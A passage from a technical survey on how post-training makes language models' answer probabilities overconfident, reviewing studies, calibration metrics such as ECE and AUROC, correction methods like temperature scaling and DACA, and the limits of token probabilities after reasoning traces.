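OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison, a pair of reliability diagrams. On a subset of MMLU, the pretrained GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.007. After reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the ECE on the same questions rose about tenfold to 0.074. A loss of ability probably doesn't explain the increase, because the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of the exams that OpenAI also gave them.

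OpenAI calculated the ECE of 0.074 by binning the probabilities of all four letters, which keeps the number low. A model that put all its probability on one letter every time and was right on 86.4% of questions, GPT-4's accuracy on MMLU as a whole, would have an ECE of only 0.068. Its chosen letters would have a gap of 0.136 between confidence and accuracy. The other three letters would each have a probability of 0 but be right about 4.5% of the time, a gap of 0.045, and they would make up three quarters of the weighted average. Unless the subset was much harder than the rest of MMLU, the post-trained GPT-4 was about as overconfident as this measure can show.

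Outsiders can't repeat the test because OpenAI never released the pretrained GPT-4. They also can't run it on other commercial models whose developers keep the pretrained version private. Newer comparisons therefore use open models, which are mostly smaller, and their results may not carry over to the largest commercial systems.

### Six open models, with and without the chat template

Post-trained models normally receive their input in a chat template, a fixed format that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. Earlier studies compared a pretrained model without the template to a post-trained model with it, so the template could have caused some of the damage to calibration. To separate the effect of the template from that of post-training, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six open models from three families on MMLU in three conditions: pretrained, post-trained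 without the template, and post-trained with it.

| Model | Accuracy, pretrained | Accuracy, post-trained with template | ECE, pretrained | ECE, post-trained without template | ECE, post-trained with template | Last ECE relative to an always-certain model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 53% |
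| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 89% |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 82% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 101% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 96% |
| Mean | 68.1% | 72.9% | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 | |

Post-training alone raised the mean ECE from 0.062 to 0.193, roughly tripling it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report this as an increase of "13.1%", meaning 13.1 percentage points. The template added another 0.027, so post-training accounts for about five sixths of the total rise. They attribute the template's share to models tending to assign higher confidence to an answer when it appears as their own.

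The last column divides each model's ECE by that of an imaginary model that has the same accuracy but gives every answer a probability of 1. If only the top letter counts, the imaginary model's ECE equals its error rate, so at 58.1% accuracy it would be 0.419. The ratio can go slightly above 100% when a few bins are underconfident. The smaller model in each family has the higher ECE, but relative to the always-certain model, the two sizes are close together and the families are far apart. Both Gemma models had nearly the ECE of the always-certain model, while the Llama models had roughly half. Something in the developers' recipes must matter a great deal, but these results can't identify it.

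The table probably counts only the top letter, although the paper describes scoring all four. If all four were scored, a model that was always certain and as accurate as the post-trained Gemma 3 (4B) would have an ECE and a Brier score of about 0.21 each. The paper reports 0.421 and 0.416, about twice as high, which is consistent with scoring only the top letter. The table's ECEs are therefore not comparable with GPT-4's 0.074.

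The sample also seems to have been only about 285 questions, or five for each of MMLU's 57 subjects, because fifteen of the paper's eighteen accuracies match multiples of 1/285. With so few answers spread over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of roughly 0.05 by chance. The pretrained models' calibration errors may therefore be mostly noise, and so may the rise of 0.022 for Llama 3.1 (70B) without the template. The increases for Gemma 3 and the smaller Qwen3 are far too large to be mostly noise.

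### Beyond option letters

Option letters are a favorable case because each answer is a single token and the model sees all the candidates before it chooses. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even their largest model chose the new option too rarely. Comparing listed options seems easier for a model than judging whether any of them is right.

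The letter test is also artificial for a chat assistant, which often starts its reply with a word like "Certainly" or "Sure". Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues got around this by starting the assistant's reply with "Answer:" and reading the next token's probabilities. This is sensible in an experiment, but a user's software that reads the first token of an ordinary reply may get the probability of an opening word like "Sure" rather than that of the answer.

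Nakkiran and colleagues tested open-ended answers on a much larger scale, in more than 650 evaluations. They used models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from several families, including Qwen, Mistral and Llama. They took up to 10,000 questions from each of four datasets, two of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. They sampled 50 answers to each question and measured the model's confidence as the share of those answers that had the most common meaning.

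When the models answered directly, in a single phrase or a full sentence, nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated, but many of the post-trained ones were not, and these were usually overconfident. Results varied much more among the post-trained models, and some were well calibrated. A developer therefore has reason to test a post-trained model's calibration, but can't know the result in advance.

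The comparison isn't fully controlled, because both kinds of model saw five solved examples in the prompt but only the post-trained models also got explicit instructions about the answer's format. In addition, Nakkiran and colleagues measured an answer-level probability, which pools all the wordings of an answer, and a single log-probability could behave differently.

This study's findings on the effect of model size differ from Anthropic's. Nakkiran and colleagues found that calibration did not improve with size in pretrained models, and their smallest models, with a billion parameters or fewer, were already well calibrated. Small models may have trouble with the lettered format rather than with uncertainty itself, which could explain the difference. Either way, calibration before post-training doesn't seem to require a large model, at least for short answers.

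### Which stage does the damage

Post-training has several stages, so comparing the first and last versions of a model doesn't show which stage raised the ECE. The theory predicts that supervised fine-tuning harms calibration less than training on preferences, because it keeps the cross-entropy loss.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared the calibration of three versions of Mistral-7B: the pretrained model, the model after supervised fine-tuning on instructions, and the fine-tuned model after direct preference optimisation. The last two are public Zephyr models. The preference-trained model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The supervised fine-tuned model could already follow instructions and converse, so training a model to be an assistant does not necessarily ruin its calibration.

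This is good evidence for the theory, but it comes from one model lineage at one size. The last stage also changed both the loss and the data, because preference training used pairs of replies that were not in the supervised model's training data. A cleaner test would fine-tune the supervised model on the preferred reply from each pair, using cross-entropy, and compare the result with the preference-trained model. If only the preference-trained model became overconfident, the loss would be the cause.

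In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured the entropy of next-token probabilities on the same lineage. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out.

| Stage | Average token entropy (nats) | Questions on which all ten sampled answers formed one group |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1.175 | 0.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.055 | 1.5% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.776 | 4.0% |

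About 70% of the fall in entropy came in the preference stage, and the probabilities became more concentrated where the theory predicts they should. More concentrated probabilities can still be well calibrated, however, because a model that has learned more can be correct more often.

Liu's results for other models vary too much to support generalising from Zephyr. In Qwen3-14B, the share of questions whose answers all fell into one group rose from 1.0% before post-training to 28.5% after it. In a Llama model trained with the Tülu 3 recipe, which applies RLVR after preference training, the share was only 0.5%. Evidently, recipes that both include direct preference optimisation can have quite different effects.

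There is evidence that supervised fine-tuning can harm calibration too. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zhu and colleagues that identified instruction tuning and synthetic training data as main causes of miscalibration. But *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024), which compared LLaVA and Qwen-VL models, which also take images as input, before and after fine-tuning on sets of questions about pictures, found that calibration improved more often than it got worse. Accuracy and average confidence both rose. These findings can be reconciled because the effect of fine-tuning on calibration depends on how closely the fine-tuning data resemble the test questions.

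### When a lower ECE reflects only higher accuracy

If an always-certain model learns to answer more questions correctly, its ECE falls, although its confidence is exactly as uninformative as before.

An experiment in *Beyond Binary Rewards* comes very close to this. It started with OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, an open model that had already been post-trained, and trained it further with RLVR on HotpotQA, whose questions each require combining several facts.

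| Measure on HotpotQA | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.4% | 61.7% |
| ECE | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Brier score | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| AUROC | 0.55 | 0.51 |

The ECE halved to 0.38, but a model with the same accuracy would get that score by claiming certainty every time. The trained model was wrong on 38.3% of questions, and its Brier score was also 0.38. Its AUROC was close to chance. On other question sets, where accuracy rose only from 47.8% to 50.8%, the ECE stayed at 0.48. The paper is mainly about confidence that models state in words or numbers, so the experiment is not direct evidence about log-probabilities. However, ECE and Brier score are calculated the same way for any confidence score.

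Comparisons between different models have the same problem. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that when GPT-4 gave its answers to US medical licensing questions an average probability of 0.96, they were right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. A user could therefore trust a probability of 0.96 much more from GPT-4, but this doesn't show that GPT-4 was better at giving its wrong answers lower probabilities. A model that is rarely wrong can give almost every answer a high probability and still be well calibrated.

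Post-training usually raises accuracy, which hides some of the harm it does to calibration. In the six-model comparison, accuracy with the template was on average 4.8 points higher than before post-training. When a model's confidence is already near 100%, each point of accuracy gained lowers its ECE by about 0.01. Gemma 3 (4B) became 8.7 points more accurate, but its ECE still rose by 0.36.

More capable models are not reliably better calibrated. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice benchmarks with two prompt wordings. Most were clearly overconfident, and the correlation between accuracy and ECE was −0.21, which is not statistically significant with so few models. Nakkiran and colleagues also found little relation between accuracy and calibration error in overconfident models,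 after accounting for the upper limit that accuracy places on the error.

### Whether discrimination falls too

Software that flags doubtful answers depends mostly on wrong answers still getting lower probabilities than right ones. This was often true in the fourteen models that Plaut and colleagues tested, seven of which are shown here.

| Chat model | Accuracy | AUROC of the answer letter's probability |
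|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 0.712 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 0.635 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.616 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 |

Unlike calibration, discrimination improved with accuracy (correlation 0.83). Falcon 7B was barely better than random guessing on either measure, so there was little knowledge for its confidence to reflect. Accuracy doesn't fully explain discrimination, since Mixtral was slightly more accurate than GPT-3.5 Turbo but its confidence was much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning distorts the information about uncertainty without erasing it.

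That is a reasonable reading, but they tested no pretrained models, so they can't say how much of the information was lost. A pretrained GPT-4 Turbo might have had an AUROC of 0.86 or 0.95. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did test both versions of each model, but they measured ECE and the Brier score, which can't replace AUROC. Both barely change when a probability goes from 0.999 to 0.99999, and an overconfident model's ranking may depend on differences that small. Anthropic's successful temperature correction is some indirect evidence that the ranking survives. Rescaling the logits adds no knowledge about which answers are right, so the information must still have been in them after RLHF.

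How well the ranking works depends heavily on the task. Liu used token entropy to detect errors and got an AUROC of 0.724 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Keeping only the half of the answers with the most favorable scores raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%. On TruthfulQA, the AUROC was 0.52, and the ranking was reversed in 12 of the 24 categories. This may be partly because the benchmark relies on misconceptions.

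On 40% of the TruthfulQA questions, all ten sampled answers fell into one group. Agreement among samples is 100% on all of these questions, so it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones and its AUROC is 0.5. Token entropy had an AUROC of 0.603 on the same questions. This signal is weak, and developers who can't see log-probabilities can't use it, but it suggests that log-probabilities can retain some information about correctness even when all the samples agree.

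Supervised fine-tuning can even improve the ranking. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) fine-tuned models on single tasks and used the prediction–rejection ratio to measure how well average token probability ranked the outputs. This ratio compares the accuracy gained by discarding the least confident answers step by step with the gain from a perfect ranking (*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) gives the formula). A random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Fine-tuning raised the ratio from 0.064 to 0.345 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, and from 0.092 to 0.370 on English-to-Afrikaans translation. On GSM8K the ratio stayed near zero. Before fine-tuning, it was exactly zero there for every confidence score in the comparison, perhaps because the model solved almost none of the problems, which left nothing to rank.

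Training with rewards can improve calibration while worsening discrimination. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) tested the reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, which includes a proper scoring rule for stated confidence, on three model families. The reward lowered the average ECE but also lowered the AUROC in all three. In the original experiment with OLMo-2, the same reward had raised the AUROC slightly, from 0.55 to 0.58, so the drop isn't inevitable. The 2026 paper's own method measures confidence by the agreement among sampled answers and trains the model so that this agreement tracks correctness. It lowered the average ECE and raised the average AUROC in every family.

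## Correcting the probabilities after training

A formula applied after training can rescale a model's probabilities to better match how often its answers are correct, but it can't separate answers that all have the same probability. How well a correction works is therefore evidence about whether post-training destroyed the information about correctness or only distorted its scale.

### Temperature scaling

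The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues applied to image classifiers and found to be often the most effective method as well. A developer collects questions with known answers, records the model's logits for the answer options, and searches for the temperature that gives the lowest average cross-entropy:

$$T^* = \arg\min_{T>0} \; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln \text{softmax}(z_n/T)_{y_n}$$

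Here $z_n$ holds the logits for question $n$ and $y_n$ is the correct option. From then on, the software divides the logits by $T^*$ whenever it computes a confidence. An overconfident model needs a $T^*$ above 1. The division doesn't change the ranking of the options within a question, so accuracy stays the same.

Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected an RLHF model's calibration with a single temperature of 2.5. They showed the improvement with calibration curves but did not report expected calibration error (ECE). They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

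When a question has two possible answers, temperature scaling divides the log-odds of a probability $p$, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, by the temperature $T$. If training multiplied all log-odds by 2.5, setting $T = 2.5$ restores them. If training added a constant instead, no single temperature restores them all. For example, if training added 2 to the log-odds of answers to two different questions, with calibrated probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, restoring the first would require $T \approx 5.9$ and restoring the second would require $T \approx 1.9$.

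| | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before training | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Log-odds before training | 0.41 | 2.20 |
| Log-odds after training | 2.41 | 4.20 |
| Probability after training | 0.92 | 0.985 |
| Temperature that restores it | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| Probability at temperature 5.9 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Probability at temperature 1.9 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Probability at temperature 2.6 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

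A temperature of about 2.6 gives the lowest cross-entropy on an equal mix of such questions. It reduces the ECE from 0.20 to 0.09 but leaves the first answer overconfident and the second underconfident.

In real models, post-training could cause either kind of damage. At the KL-regularised optimum described earlier, a single temperature of 5.3 would bring all five probabilities in the example back to within 0.03 of their correct values. A reward that favors the model's top answer by the same margin on every question would instead add a constant, as in the table.

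Subtracting 2 from the log-odds would fully correct the probabilities in the table. Platt scaling fits both a multiplier and an offset, so it covers both cases. Isotonic regression is more flexible and can fit any step function that never decreases. But none of these methods can reverse the order of two scores. If training had added 4 to the first answer's log-odds and 2 to the second's, the first would have ended at 0.988, above the second's 0.985, and restoring their original order would require information beyond these two numbers.

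Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, show the same limit in practice. Across 36 combinations of reasoning model and dataset, they scored each response by the geometric mean of its token probabilities and corrected the scores with isotonic regression. They fitted the regression without correctness labels, using whether a second sampled response reached the same answer. The average ECE fell from 0.197 to 0.069, but the AUROC went from 0.655 to 0.647. A score trained with correctness labels on the models' internal states reached an AUROC of 0.732, so those states contained information about correctness that the average token probability did not capture.

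### A temperature for every token

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, argue that a single temperature suits language models badly because only a few tokens in a reply carry facts, and because RLHF harms calibration more for some types of token than for others. Their method, adaptive temperature scaling, adds one small network layer that uses the model's last internal state to predict a separate temperature for each token. As with a single temperature, the ranking of the possible next tokens stays the same.

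Xie and colleagues trained this layer on Alpaca GPT-4, a general set of instructions with good replies. When the model's top token matches the reply, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. When it doesn't, the target is equal probability for every token in the vocabulary, which pushes the temperature up. They gave the two cases equal weight. If the layer could set the top token's probability freely, equal weights would make that probability almost exactly equal to the share of cases in which the token is right. With a weight of 0.6 on the wrong cases, a token that is right 80% of the time would get a probability of only 0.73. In their tests, a weight of 0.6 helped on MMLU but began to hurt on TriviaQA.

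| Model | Test | ECE before | ECE with one temperature | ECE with adaptive temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat (7B) | MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |
| Llama 2 Chat (13B) | MMLU | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.092 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.150 | 0.065 | 0.061 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.484 | 0.443 | 0.192 |
| Qwen Chat (7B) | MMLU | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.050 |
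| | TriviaQA | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.254 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.372 | 0.313 | 0.165 |

These are good results, given that none of the test questions resemble the training data. But the comparison puts the single temperature at a disadvantage, because Xie and colleagues fitted it to every token of the Alpaca replies, and most of those tokens have nothing to do with getting a fact right. Later experiments show that a single temperature does much better when it is fitted to the right kind of question.

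The Brier scores after correction roughly indicate how informative the probabilities still are. For a perfectly calibrated score, the Brier score equals $a(1-a)$ minus the variance of the confidence values, where $a$ is the accuracy. A constant confidence equal to the accuracy has no variance, so it scores $a(1-a)$. On MMLU, Qwen Chat's corrected Brier score was 0.190, well below the 0.245 for a constant, so its probabilities still distinguished many right answers from wrong ones. The gap was much smaller for the 7B Llama model, which scored 0.227 against 0.249. On TruthfulQA, all three models scored worse after correction than a constant would have, with the 7B Llama model at 0.264 against 0.218.

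Learning a temperature for each token is also harder than these ECEs suggest. *Draft Calibration for Speculative Decoding* (2026) tried it for a different purpose, to match a small model's probabilities to those of the larger model it drafts for. The ideal temperature for each token would have helped considerably, but the layers trained to set it did no better than one global temperature, and some did slightly worse.

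### Fine-tuning on questions with known answers

Calibration-aware fine-tuning changes the model itself. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, trained four open chat models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) and OpenBookQA (school science). The loss was cross-entropy on the letter of the correct answer, so the method in effect uses the pretraining loss to undo what preference training did.

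Xiao and colleagues describe the limits of the method with two regimes. The threshold between them is the highest accuracy that any version of a network can reach with an ECE of exactly 0. Below it, in the calibratable regime, a model can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, but above it, in the non-calibratable regime, some calibration error must remain. They prove that at any given accuracy, some model has an ECE of at most twice the distance between that accuracy and the threshold. If the threshold is 60%, for example, some model with 55% accuracy has an ECE of at most 0.10.

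Nobody knows how to compute the threshold for a real network, so a developer can't tell in advance which regime a model is in. The threshold also doesn't limit corrections made outside the network. For example, giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's average accuracy produces an ordinary ECE of 0, whatever that accuracy is.

A second version of the method aims for higher accuracy. It trains the model to predict the text of the question as well as the answer, and adds a penalty for miscalibration. To apply the penalty, the software sorts the training questions into bins by confidence, measures the accuracy in each bin, and pulls the model's confidence towards that accuracy. It repeats this after every round of training.

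| Model | ECE before | One temperature | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with penalty | Accuracy before | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tülu (8B) | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.090 | 62.3% | 64.1% | 83.4% |
| Vicuna (7B) | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.047 | 43.4% | 44.8% | 60.2% |
| Olmo 2 (7B) | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.099 | 62.1% | 66.1% | 85.1% |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.098 | 63.3% | 65.1% | 83.0% |

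The plain version improved both calibration and accuracy in all four models. The second version's extra 15 to 19 points of accuracy probably reflect something specific to the three training sets, because its accuracy was about the same as the plain version's on ARC-Challenge, a science test that none of the models saw in this fine-tuning.

Changing the weights also risks changing how the model chats. GPT-4 compared replies from the plainly fine-tuned models with replies from the originals, and preferred the fine-tuned version in 62% of cases for Olmo 2, 52% for Llama, 47% for Mistral and 46% for Vicuna. Any loss in chat quality therefore seems small. All the calibration tests were multiple-choice, so they don't show whether calibration would also improve for free-text answers.

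### The pretrained model as a reference

Labelled questions are expensive in fields like medicine, where experts have to write the answers. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for labels by using the pretrained model, which is usually well calibrated, as a reference. A straightforward way to do this is to run both models on unlabelled questions and choose the temperature that minimizes the KL divergence between the post-trained model's probabilities and the pretrained model's.

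Fitting the temperature to match the pretrained model's probabilities makes it too high when the two models prefer different answers. Suppose the pretrained model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3, while the post-trained model gives B 0.95. No temperature can make the post-trained model favor A, so the closest it can get is 0.5 for each, which takes an infinite temperature. Every such question raises the fitted temperature. A more basic problem is that the pretrained model's confidence reflects its own accuracy. If post-training made a model 5 percentage points more accurate, copying the old confidence would make it underconfident by about 5 points.

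Luo and colleagues therefore use only the questions on which both models choose the same option, a method they call Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA). The method still fits a single temperature, so accuracy doesn't change. On MMLU, they fitted a separate temperature for each of the 57 subjects and averaged the resulting ECEs.

| Model | ECE before | DACA, no labels | Temperature fitted with labels |
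|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (8B) | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Yi 1.5 (34B) | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |

DACA did about as well as temperature scaling fitted with labels, but each subject has few labelled questions for fitting, which puts the labelled method at a disadvantage. Part of the remaining error is probably noise from small test sets.

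The method also worked after different kinds of post-training. For versions of Llama 3.1 (8B) on MedMCQA, it reduced the ECE from 0.149 to 0.046 after supervised fine-tuning, from 0.251 to 0.054 after preference training, and from 0.252 to 0.060 after RLVR. One temperature removed most of the error at each stage, which is good evidence that post-training mainly distorts the scale for lettered answers.

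Discarding every question on which the pretrained and post-trained models disagree wastes data. In *SupportCal*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a median disagreement rate across models of 28.9% on MedMCQA and 46.7% on MathQA. Adding back around half of these questions lowered the ECE, while adding all of them raised it again. Their method gives each disputed question a weight between 0 and 1, which is high when the pretrained model gave the new answer nearly as high a probability as its own, and when other pretrained models of similar size did too. Across 12 models on MedMCQA, the ECE averaged 0.051 with these weights and 0.067 with DACA. For Gemma 3 (4B), it fell from 0.504 before correction to 0.092 with DACA and 0.029 with the weights.

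For free-text answers, *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) feeds the post-trained model's answer to its pretrained counterpart and uses the average probability that the pretrained model gives to the tokens as the confidence score. This reduced the average ECE from 0.370 to 0.164 across three models and five datasets. To avoid running a second model on every answer, Tan and colleagues also trained a linear map from the post-trained model's final internal states to the pretrained model's, which gave an average ECE of 0.186. They conclude from the success of such a simple map that post-training does not entirely erase the information needed for calibration. However, their result concerns internal states, so some of that information may be missing from the log-probabilities.

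The pretrained model stops being a useful reference once the post-trained model reasons at length. Zollo and colleagues tested five Qwen3 reasoning models against their pretrained versions on five datasets. When the pretrained model scored only the final answer, the AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.51, about chance. When it scored the whole response, including the reasoning, the AUROC was between 0.34 and 0.43, so wrong answers tended to get higher scores than right ones. Zollo and colleagues suggest this happens because long reasoning traces are too unlike the text the pretrained model was trained on, and because the post-trained model has become far more capable than its reference.

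### Using a correction on other questions

A temperature fitted on one set of questions adjusts the model's probabilities to match its accuracy on that set. Suppose a model gives every answer a probability of 0.98 and gets 80% right on a two-option test. A temperature of 2.8 lowers its confidence to 0.80. If the model then gets only 60% right on a harder test, its confidence will still be 0.80, and the ECE will be 0.20.

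Tan and colleagues measured this effect by fitting corrections to Llama 3.1 (8B) on one of four question sets and testing them on the others. On the sets used for fitting, the ECE averaged 0.063 for temperature scaling and 0.203 for the linear map. On the new sets, temperature scaling's ECE rose by an average of 0.089, to roughly 0.15, while the linear map's hardly changed. Temperature scaling was therefore still the better calibrated of the two, although Tan and colleagues conclude that it fails when accuracy shifts.

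Other tests also show that corrections partly carry over to new data. Xiao and colleagues applied their corrections to ARC-Challenge without refitting. The average ECE across the four models was 0.118 before correction, 0.076 with a single temperature and 0.042 after plain fine-tuning, although the temperature did slightly better for Llama and Vicuna. Zollo and colleagues found that their isotonic correction still helped when applied to other languages or other sets of factual questions, but moving it between two sets of mathematics problems raised the ECE from 0.101 without correction to 0.140.

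These tests change the questions but keep the model fixed, whereas a provider may replace the model that a developer's software uses. In the Llama 3.1 results, for example, the ECE before correction was 0.149 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.251 after preference training, so a temperature fitted to the earlier version would probably leave the later one overconfident. RLVR then barely changed the ECE, so the same temperature might have worked for the versions before and after it.

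### Who can apply these methods

| Method | Needed from the post-trained model | Also needed |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling, lettered answers | Probabilities of the options | Labelled questions |
| Adaptive temperature scaling | Internal states and all logits | Instructions with good replies |
| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | Weights that the developer can change | Labelled questions |
| DACA | Probabilities of the options | Unlabelled questions and a pretrained model |
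| SupportCal | Probabilities of the options | Unlabelled questions and several pretrained models |
| BaseCal, scoring the answer again | Text of the answer | The model's own pretrained version |
| BaseCal, linear map | Internal states | The model's own pretrained version |

DACA can use a pretrained model other than the one the post-trained model was built from. Luo and colleagues used three small open models to correct GPT-4o, whose pretrained version is not public. On MedMCQA, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.212 to 0.070 with Gemma 3 (12B), 0.078 with Qwen2.5 (7B) and 0.080 with Llama 3 (8B). A developer without access to GPT-4o's weights could do the same, but only while the API returns probabilities for the answer letters.

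Temperature scaling a free-text answer requires the probabilities of the whole vocabulary at each position, but an API that returns five alternatives per position leaves out most of them. A developer can instead compute one confidence score per answer and fit Platt scaling or isotonic regression to those scores. This needs only the log-probabilities of the tokens the model wrote and some labelled answers. The developer would have to check the fit again for each new task and model version.

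## The probability of an answer after a reasoning trace

A reasoning model works through a problem in text, called a trace, before it answers. By the time it writes the answer, the trace has usually reached a conclusion, and the answer's tokens only repeat it. Those tokens therefore have a probability close to 1 whether the conclusion is right or wrong. Most of the model's uncertainty is about which trace it will write, and a single trace can't show how many others would have reached a different answer.

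### Two probabilities for one answer

An API that returns log-probabilities gives the answer-token probability, $P(a \mid q, z)$. This is the probability of answer $a$ given the question $q$ and the one trace $z$ that the model wrote. The answer-level probability, $P(a \mid q)$, is the probability that the model ends at $a$ over all the traces it might have written. It is an average of answer-token probabilities in which each trace counts in proportion to its own probability:

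$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid q) \, P(a \mid q, z)$$

Suppose that seven of every ten reasoning traces for a two-option question lead to A and three lead to B. After any trace, the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to the option the trace leads to and 0.01 to the other. The answer-level probability of A is then 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70.

| Trace the user happens to get | Answer | Answer-token probability | Answer-level probability |
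|---|---|---|---|
| One of the seven | A | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| One of the three | B | 0.99 | 0.30 |

If the model is calibrated at the answer level, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%, but the user sees a probability of 99% with either one. Correcting the scores afterwards can't separate the two cases because both have the same score.

The entropy of the model's answer is 0.61 nats before it writes a trace and 0.06 nats once the trace is complete. About 91% of the uncertainty about the answer therefore comes from uncertainty about which trace the model will write.

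A developer also can't get the answer-level probability by reading the probability of A right after the question. That is the probability that the model would answer A without reasoning, which may be very different on a hard problem.

### Why the sum has to be estimated

*Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same sum to define a model's confidence and points out that nobody can compute it, because a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows $10^{1200}$ possible traces of 300 tokens.

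The probability of the one trace the model wrote is no substitute for the probability of the answer. If each of a trace's 2,000 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole trace has a probability of $0.9^{2000}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-92}$. Traces that lead to right answers have probabilities this small too. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) notes that an answer can be very probable because many traces support it, even if no single trace dominates.

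The practical way to estimate the sum is to sample several traces and calculate the share that reach each answer. *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) shows that this estimate is unbiased, but that its squared error falls only in inverse proportion to the number of samples. For a true probability of 0.70, the typical error is about 0.20 with five samples, 0.14 with ten and 0.06 with fifty.

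A developer who sees only text can estimate the answer-level probability nearly as well as one who sees every token's probability. With token probabilities, a developer could average those of the answer tokens over the sampled traces instead of counting answers. In the example with A and B, that lowers the variance by only 5%, because each probability is so close to 0 or 1 that averaging is almost the same as counting.

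Li and colleagues compared these scores on nine post-trained open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They balanced each test set to contain equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a model whose confidence was always 100% would have an ECE of 0.50. MATH is a set of advanced mathematics problems.

| Confidence score | GSM8K: ECE | GSM8K: AUROC | MATH: ECE | MATH: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
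| Probability of the whole response | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.790 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.484 | 0.607 | 0.437 | 0.739 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.289 | 0.664 | 0.158 | 0.795 |

On GSM8K, the probability of the answer tokens was almost as badly calibrated as assigning every answer 100% confidence. The probability of the whole response is useless as an estimate of the chance that the answer is correct, but it ranked answers fairly well. Li and colleagues attribute this to length, since wrong answers tended to come with longer responses, which have lower probabilities. Agreement was much better calibrated, though still not well calibrated on GSM8K. Part of its remaining error may come from the balancing, which lowers accuracy to 50% on questions that a model usually gets right.

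They also tried to approximate the sum from a single trace. Their method uses the model's attention weights to find up to ten tokens in the trace that matter most to the answer. It then replaces them one at a time with any alternative with a probability above 0.01, and adds up the results. The ECE fell to 0.336 on GSM8K and 0.258 on MATH, but the AUROC hardly changed on GSM8K and fell to 0.695 on MATH. Changing one token at a time covers only close variants of the original trace, so it misses traces that take a different approach and reach another answer.

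### The decision token in Qwen3 models

Yaldiz and colleagues studied tasks whose answer is a single token, such as an option letter or "Unsafe", which they call the decision token. They trained three Qwen3 models on 500 questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense, and separately on 500 prompts from OpenAI's content-moderation dataset. They tested the models on the remaining data and on two datasets not used for training, OpenBookQA and XSTest (a set of safe and unsafe prompts).

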